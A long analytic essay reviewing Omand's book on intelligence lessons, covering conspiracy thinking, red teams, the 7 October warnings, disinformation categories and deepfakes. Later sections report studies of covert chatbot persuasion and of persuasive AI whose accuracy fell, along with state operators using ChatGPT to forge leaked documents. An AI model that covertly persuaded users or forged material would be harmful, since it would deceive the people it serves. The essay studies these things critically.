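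Peter Wright of MI5, the British security service, picked up the obsession from Angleton. Omand told Janes that Wright decided Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister, was a Soviet agent. Because MI5's leaders had not exposed Wilson, Wright concluded that the director general and his deputy must be Soviet agents too. He and his colleagues then persuaded themselves that the KGB had murdered Hugh Gaitskell, Wilson's predecessor as Labour leader, to make way for Wilson. Omand says that Soviet sources have since shown all this to be nonsense, and that the suspicions destroyed people's careers.

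No fact could count against the theory, because Wright could treat any objector as another conspirator. This breaks a basic rule of probability, that a finding can make a hypothesis more likely only if the opposite finding would have made it less likely. If MI5's leaders had denounced Wilson, Wright would have taken it as proof of guilt. Their failure to denounce him should therefore have been at least slight evidence of innocence, but Wright took that as proof of guilt too. Officials who treated both Iraqi weapons and Iraqi denials as signs of a weapons programme made a milder version of the same error, and Omand himself compared their reasoning to conspiracy theories.

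The book has a checklist for recognising a conspiracy narrative, which Percy calls useful in his Coldspur review and places on pages 142–143. Wright's case alone shows two warning signs. The number of conspirators grows whenever evidence fails to appear, and the believer can't name anything that would change his mind. Omand also suggests starting with a realistic estimate of how likely a conspiracy is. Inverse quotes him as saying that even in secret intelligence, "cockups outnumber conspiracies by a large margin".

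Percy objects that Omand is too sure of his own version. Omand writes that government inquiries cleared Roger Hollis, the director general whom Wright suspected, and that later KGB defectors confirmed their finding. Percy says the question was left very much open. His objection doesn't support the theory about Wilson, but Philby was guilty, and an agency that dismissed every suspicion as obsession would have missed him.

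### Does it help to know about bias?

Omand seems to give two answers on whether knowing about biases protects people from them. He told Janes that once you explain these biases, "a lot of the risk evaporates". But McKend takes from the book that knowing about biases does not protect you, and Inverse reports the same point from the chapter on our own demons.

The contradiction is smaller in context. Omand was talking about groupthink, and he immediately added that a sensible leader can pause the discussion and ask somebody to argue the opposite case. So the knowledge is useful if it leads someone to act. It is less useful to people trying to correct their own biases because, as Omand told Recorded Future, "you don't know you're being affected by them".

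The Iraq case is evidence against the more hopeful answer. The Butler committee calls it "a well-known phenomenon within intelligence communities" that the memory of a past failure leads to over-estimation the next time. It found that this had happened with Iraq, where past under-estimates influenced the JIC for longer than past over-estimates did. If the danger was as well known as the committee says, knowing about it was not enough to prevent the error.

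Teaching may still help, but perhaps for a different reason. Goodman and Omand, in *What Analysts Need to Understand*, describe a course at King's College London for British intelligence analysts. They value it most for letting analysts from every part of the intelligence community discuss ideas about their profession. These discussions would help people notice each other's mistakes, which is easier than noticing their own.

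### Red teams and dissenters

Omand's remedies mostly follow from this. He wants analysis to be "a team sport", so that colleagues can point out when someone is playing down inconvenient evidence. A leader can ask a second group, a red team, to challenge the first, or appoint one member to attack the conclusion before it goes out. The leader can also call a half-hour break, during which, Omand told Recorded Future, somebody may mention that the young expert in the room doesn't agree.

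The Butler committee also saw a case for red teams and devil's advocates, partly because an agency with many problems to cover may have so few experts on each that nobody challenges an eccentric view.

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate unit for years, which Inverse cites as an example of the systematic checks that Richards Heuer wanted. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report, the head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government, but the four warnings did not prevent the surprise.

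Sincere dissenters fared no better. IDA, an American defence research institute, says that junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm more than once and were ignored. Lawfare describes a report warning that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took. Junior intelligence officials say they flagged the report to senior officers, who ignored them.

If a unit is appointed to object whatever the evidence, readers learn little from the fact that it has objected, and have to study its argument to judge whether the objection has merit. A sincere dissenter with nothing to gain from objecting should be more persuasive. In Israel, though, both kinds of critic were addressing people who had already made up their minds, and the sincere dissenters were junior, so their superiors could disregard them because of their rank.

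The Israeli case shows that a government can adopt the remedy and still be surprised. But it is one failure, and a red team's successes would be much harder to see because, as Omand points out, agencies keep their successes secret so that they can repeat them.

Correcting one bias by leaning the other way is also risky. Analysts assessing Iraq read ambiguous signs as threatening, while those in Israel read them as harmless. Israel Hayom (2026) quotes a military intelligence investigation that found officers had interpreted unusual Hamas activity as a response to an exercise or to an expected Israeli move. Hours before the attack, the general in charge of the south reported that everyone he had consulted put the chance of an imminent assault at almost zero. Always assuming the worst would have helped in Israel, but much the same habit misled the JIC.

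### Safe spaces

At the book's launch, Omand was asked which one change would most improve government decisions. He chose "safe spaces", meaning private meetings between senior ministers and their senior professional advisers, without the ministers' political aides. There, nobody would have to posture, officials could say what a policy would really take, and either side could admit to being wrong. He told Recorded Future that leaders need this privacy because they don't want to lose face by changing their minds.

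This deals with the fear of speaking up, which is a real problem, but not with a belief that everyone in the room shares. By Omand's own account, the members of the JIC all believed Saddam had the weapons. A small private meeting also shuts out people who might disagree. In his statement on the Iraq Inquiry, John Chilcot said that a Cabinet committee, and then the full Cabinet, should have considered policy on several occasions, including the decision that Iraq had breached its obligations. Privacy would do more good if ministers used it to rehearse the argument before a wider meeting and invited somebody who thought they were wrong.

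### Negotiation and trust

Lessons eight and nine apply the same advice to dealings with other people. A negotiator should work out what the other side wants, look for a result that benefits both, and privately settle on a "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, in case the talks fail. In McKend's summary, partnerships last when each side brings something different, such as British expertise and American resources. Purely transactional deals break down when one partner needs more than the other.

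In his Coldspur review, Percy calls this part of the book "a bit preachy and idealistic". He asks whether an agreement with the Taliban would have meant anything, and recalls British officials who expected Stalin to behave like a decent English gentleman. He also wonders whether alliances depend too much on personalities, since a President Trump or a Brexit might disrupt them. Finally, he objects that correct analysis achieves nothing without political will.

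Stalin's case supports Omand more than it counts against him. The officials Percy describes were mirror imaging, which the eighth lesson warns against. Understanding an opponent doesn't require trusting him, and a BATNA is a plan for doing without his agreement.

Omand has a partial reply on alliances. He calls "trust" a slippery word and prefers "trustworthiness", which he says comes from seeing that the other side keeps its promises and acts as it says it will. A partner can check this, and it lets Omand distinguish the professionals from the politicians. In October 2020, he said that Trump's tweets made American policy harder to read but that cooperation between the British and American intelligence and defence communities was closer than ever. The relationship had also survived the Suez crisis and Edward Heath's quarrel with Henry Kissinger.

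But another answer he gave that evening shows the limits of the reply, because politicians could still cut off professionals who had remained trustworthy. European police and intelligence professionals all wanted to go on sharing detailed data with Britain after Brexit, but he said they might lose access because the British government would not accept the jurisdiction of the European Court of Justice.

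The distinction doesn't help with political will either, because an analyst can estimate whether an ally will fight but cannot give it the will to do so. Percy's example is Afghanistan, whose government had American training, equipment and intelligence but would not resist the Taliban. He argues that intelligence analysts should have assessed that government's resolve before the United States planned its withdrawal. Omand's method covers that kind of assessment.

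## What does the book say about deepfakes and digital subversion, and how has it held up?

Lessons seven and ten are about people who try to mislead others, whether by faking evidence or through digital subversion, which means using the internet to weaken public confidence in a state or set its citizens against one another. Omand told Janes that these aims are very traditional and that people can now pursue them digitally. *The threats from modern digital subversion and sedition* (Omand, 2018) had already listed the main methods: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the use of information as a weapon, and social media messages aimed at chosen groups.

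### Three kinds of harmful information

Omand sorts harmful information by whether it is true and, if it is false, whether the person spreading it knows that. Huminski sets out the definitions in Diplomatic Courier:

- **Disinformation:** falsehood that someone spreads knowingly.
- **Misinformation:** falsehood that someone spreads in the belief that it is true.
- **Malinformation:** true material that its owner meant to keep private, and that someone releases to do harm.

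The scheme is older than the book. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan set it out in *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe.

Helmer (2020), in *In Search of British Intelligence*, a hostile review, quotes Omand's examples of malinformation. Russian hackers took emails from the chairman of the Democratic National Committee, which WikiLeaks published during the 2016 American election, and a similar operation hit Emmanuel Macron's party the following year. (The chairman in question, John Podesta, actually chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. Hackers also stole the committee's own emails.)

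The "Pizzagate" affair, which Omand described to Big Issue North, involves all three. People claimed that hacked emails contained coded messages about a satanic paedophile ring, which Clinton and an associate supposedly ran from the basement of a pizza parlour. The emails were malinformation. The story about the code was disinformation if its inventors knew it was false, and it became misinformation once believers passed it on. One believer took a gun to the restaurant to rescue the children, but no children were being held there and the restaurant had no basement.

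The distinction matters for choosing a response. In passages Helmer quotes, Omand says that reputable news outlets publish corrections and that the better class of politician will correct the record. Corrections can work for misinformation because the speaker would rather be right, but someone spreading disinformation has no such wish. Huminski welcomes the categories because after 2016 people seemed to call everything disinformation, but he thinks acting on them is harder than defining them. One reason is that a reader can seldom tell what the sender knew.

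### Manipulation and faking

Some manipulation involves no false statements. Omand uses "framing" to describe how television producers set viewers' expectations with opening music and a short clip. He gave Janes the example of COVID-19 graphs shown on television for about ten seconds while a presenter pointed to a rising line. Viewers had no time to read the scale, so they got an emotional signal and little else. Such a graph may be accurate and public, in which case it fits none of the three categories.

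A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that passes for a recording of a real person or event. The book's most useful advice for dealing with deepfakes is about documents. In a passage Coldspur quotes, Omand says an intelligence officer must ask who wrote a report, when they wrote it, and whether they knew the facts at first hand. If the report came through a chain of sources, malice or exaggeration could have entered at every step.

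Those questions apply equally to a video. Unlike a search for odd shadows or badly drawn hands, they would still help if the fake were perfect. But they are hard to answer for a clip that a friend has forwarded from a stranger, and often the best a viewer can do is put off believing it.

### From advertising to belief

Omand's larger fear is about how the internet makes money. At the book's launch, he explained that when someone opens a web page, an online auction determines which advertisements fill it. Companies have used data on the person's past behaviour to group them with others who share, say, a hundred characteristics (he told Janes it could be up to 1,000). He doesn't think this is all bad. If he searches for "1984", he will probably find George Orwell's novel, while someone with a different browsing history may find events from that year.

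Political campaigns can use the same system. Omand told Big Issue North that campaigns twenty years earlier relied mainly on television broadcasts and street posters, which everybody could see. Now a campaign can tell different stories to different voters, and opponents may never see a claim they could have challenged. Emotional messages attract the most attention. With repetition, a supporter moves from thinking "I'd like that to be true" to thinking the claim is "as good as true".

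The account is plausible, but Omand doesn't measure it. At the launch he said such messages may have had a big impact on the Brexit referendum. He told Big Issue North that nobody knew what, if anything, Russia had done in that referendum, because the government didn't seem to want to know.

Later research casts some doubt on the importance of personal data. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive, but overall those tailored to the reader's personal details were not significantly more persuasive than the others. The experiment did not test months of repetition or the use of targeting to keep a message away from people who would object to it.

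### Hidden targeting or open persuasion?

Conversation has turned out to be much more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more telling because people had to give money, not just report a new opinion.

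Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

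Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. The covert chatbot could present its arguments only when the topic came up, while the open one could do so from the start. The covert chatbot also argued against what users believed, whereas Omand worries about messages people already want to hear. His account of repetition could therefore still be right. But the result is evidence against the fear that a chatbot could covertly reverse people's opinions over a couple of months.

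Open persuasion now looks like the larger danger to each person it reaches. But it reaches only people who take part in the conversation, while an advertisement reaches people who never asked for it. This limit matters less as more people take their questions to chatbots.

This is a problem for Omand's advice, because he mostly warns readers about emotion. In an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A reader who has learned to distrust angry posts may be poorly prepared for a calm, detailed argument with some false claims.

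The same ability can also correct false beliefs, perhaps better than Omand expected. He told Inverse that just giving conspiracy believers the facts doesn't work, and that the truth must be as emotionally satisfying as the conspiracy. He had put more faith in argument in a talk reported in SC Magazine's *Darkest hour cyber war clouds gather as unprecedented threat looms*, where he wanted quicker rebuttals from a government with a reputation for telling the truth.

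*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gives some support for arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, which answered the particular evidence each person found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Huminski, however, found that neither evidence nor logic made any difference to a relative who thought several thousand Chinese troops were stationed in Canada.

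### What hostile states have been doing

Recent influence operations look rather old-fashioned compared with these experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's article *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

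A forged leak is disinformation that pretends to be malinformation. It is more believable because so many real leaks have come before it.

The Iranian operators made up seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under the invented names in about a dozen outlets. The operators' AI-written social media comments, which are closer to what Omand feared, appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches. Neither an official denial nor a published article shows that anyone changed their mind.

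### The attack of 2027

Omand combines these methods in a fictional attack on Britain, which reviewers describe only in outline. McKend says it is set in 2027, when internal and external enemies destabilise the country with cyberattacks and misinformation. Huminski also mentions deepfakes and "active measures", a Soviet term for covert political operations. He compares the story to the work of P.W. Singer and August Cole, who write thrillers about future wars.

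Cyberattacks and false stories could reinforce each other. If a cyberattack cut off power or stopped payments, people would want to know who was to blame. Someone could then use a deepfake to blame the wrong party before the government knew who was responsible.

With 2027 a few weeks away, several of the conditions for such an attack are in place, including a hostile state willing to act. Metreweli (2025), the head of MI6 (formally SIS), said in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* that Russia was testing Britain with tactics "just below the threshold of war", including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An expert quoted in RUSI's *How Putin will now target the UK, according to experts and insiders* (2026) called such attacks "implausibly deniable", because Russia denies them even though everyone knows it is responsible.

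An attacker also needs access to the systems it wants to disrupt. In his article for Centrum Balticum, Omand points to Chinese malware found in American infrastructure, which he says was planted so that China could cause disruption in a crisis. This shows that a state can prepare such an attack well in advance, though not that anyone has done so in Britain.

Deepfakes are easy to make, but their record in elections is less alarming than the story suggests. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that journalists at *Wired* had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation. In the deceptive cases, people could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

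The study covers only the cases journalists noticed and doesn't measure their effect on votes. The technology has also improved since. Opponents have weeks to expose a fake during an election, whereas in the kind of emergency Omand describes, a fake might cause harm within a few hours.

It is harder to say how far the British public would be deceived. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, finds no single view of the scale of these threats or how they have changed.

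### A spring day in 2028

The closing chapter moves forward to a warm spring day in Trafalgar Square in 2028, when representative democracy has recovered. Percy lists the three measures that Omand imagines have brought this about:

1. Schools have completed a major five-year programme to teach critical thinking for the digital world.
2. The public has become much less vulnerable to online manipulation. The new American president has helped by calling a global conference on internet norms in 2025, attended by democratic governments, civil society groups, internet companies and the advertising industry.
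3. Britain has strengthened its defences against cyber-coercion, the use of cyberattacks to force a government's hand.

According to the passage Helmer quotes, the government has invested more in the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Automatic systems detect malware and remove bad websites from the .uk domain. Britain and the United States have also carried out a few highly targeted cyberattacks to show that they will defend themselves.

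Reviewers disagreed about this part of the book. Huminski thought the lesson on digital subversion was the strongest of the last three, and praised its use of SEES and its fictional attack. Percy found the argument "mushier" here than elsewhere. He complained that Omand's warning about new forms of information warfare was "all very vague and unspecific", and called the 2025 conference "pure Kumbaya wish-fulfilment", though he allowed that stronger cyber defences might be realistic. The blogger Terence Eden thought the last chapter was a fantasy "at complete odds with the rest of the book".

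The two main verdicts are compatible, since Huminski mostly praised the book's account of the threat and Percy mostly criticised its remedies. Even Huminski said it was "a bridge too far" to expect the public to match professional analysts, and he agreed with others that teaching citizens to do better was "a generational challenge".

Omand had partly anticipated the criticism. At the launch he called himself "an incorrigible optimist" and said he had to be careful because this tended to infect his analysis. But he saw "straws in the wind" in Twitter's labelling of some of Donald Trump's posts and Facebook's removal of a great deal of false material about COVID-19. He also thought "sunlight" would rob much of the material of its power once people understood how advertisers targeted them. The following March he told Recorded Future that American democracy had survived its challenge, but that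 democracies had to take care to protect themselves.

Percy's complaint holds even if we read the 2028 scene more kindly, as an exercise in strategic notice rather than an estimate. A hopeful future can serve that purpose as well as a frightening one, but working back from the conference should have led Omand to ask what would happen if the new president didn't want one.

### What happened to the hopes

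No American president called the conference. Trump became president in 2025, and that April his administration closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation.

The platforms also moved away from what Omand had hoped. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and a month later restored Trump's account, which the previous managers had banned. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Omand had expected advertisers to keep pressing the platforms because they didn't want to appear beside abusive material. But the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, the industry group set up for that purpose, closed in August 2024, days after Musk's company sued over the group.

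Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including foreign interference, but leaves most lawful falsehoods alone. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union in 2025 because they objected to new rules on transparency and targeting. Their withdrawal reduces the targeted advertising Omand worried about, but people can still post the same claims for free.

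Omand wanted to strengthen Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but attacks have increased. In October 2025 the centre reported that it had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in a year, up from 89 the year before.

English schools are behind Omand's timetable. A five-year programme would have had to begin by the spring of 2023 to finish by the spring of 2028. In November 2025 the government said it would make citizenship lessons compulsory in primary schools, with media literacy included. It planned to introduce the new curriculum in September 2028, a few months after Omand's day in Trafalgar Square. The Loop's *How information warfare is transforming the UK's security landscape*, an academic blog post, still lists public campaigns to develop "critical information literacy" among the things the government must do.

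Trials suggest such teaching is worthwhile. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short set of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. They made no difference in a largely rural part of northern India, and only the American improvement was still measurable several weeks later.

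A longer course did better. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, ran a randomised trial with more than 13,000 teenagers in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Those who took a series of classroom sessions became better at telling true information from false, and were still better at it four months later. This is the closest test of what Omand proposed, and it supports starting in schools. But a student can stop and check the single claim in a false headline, while a persuasive chatbot may make dozens of claims in a few minutes.
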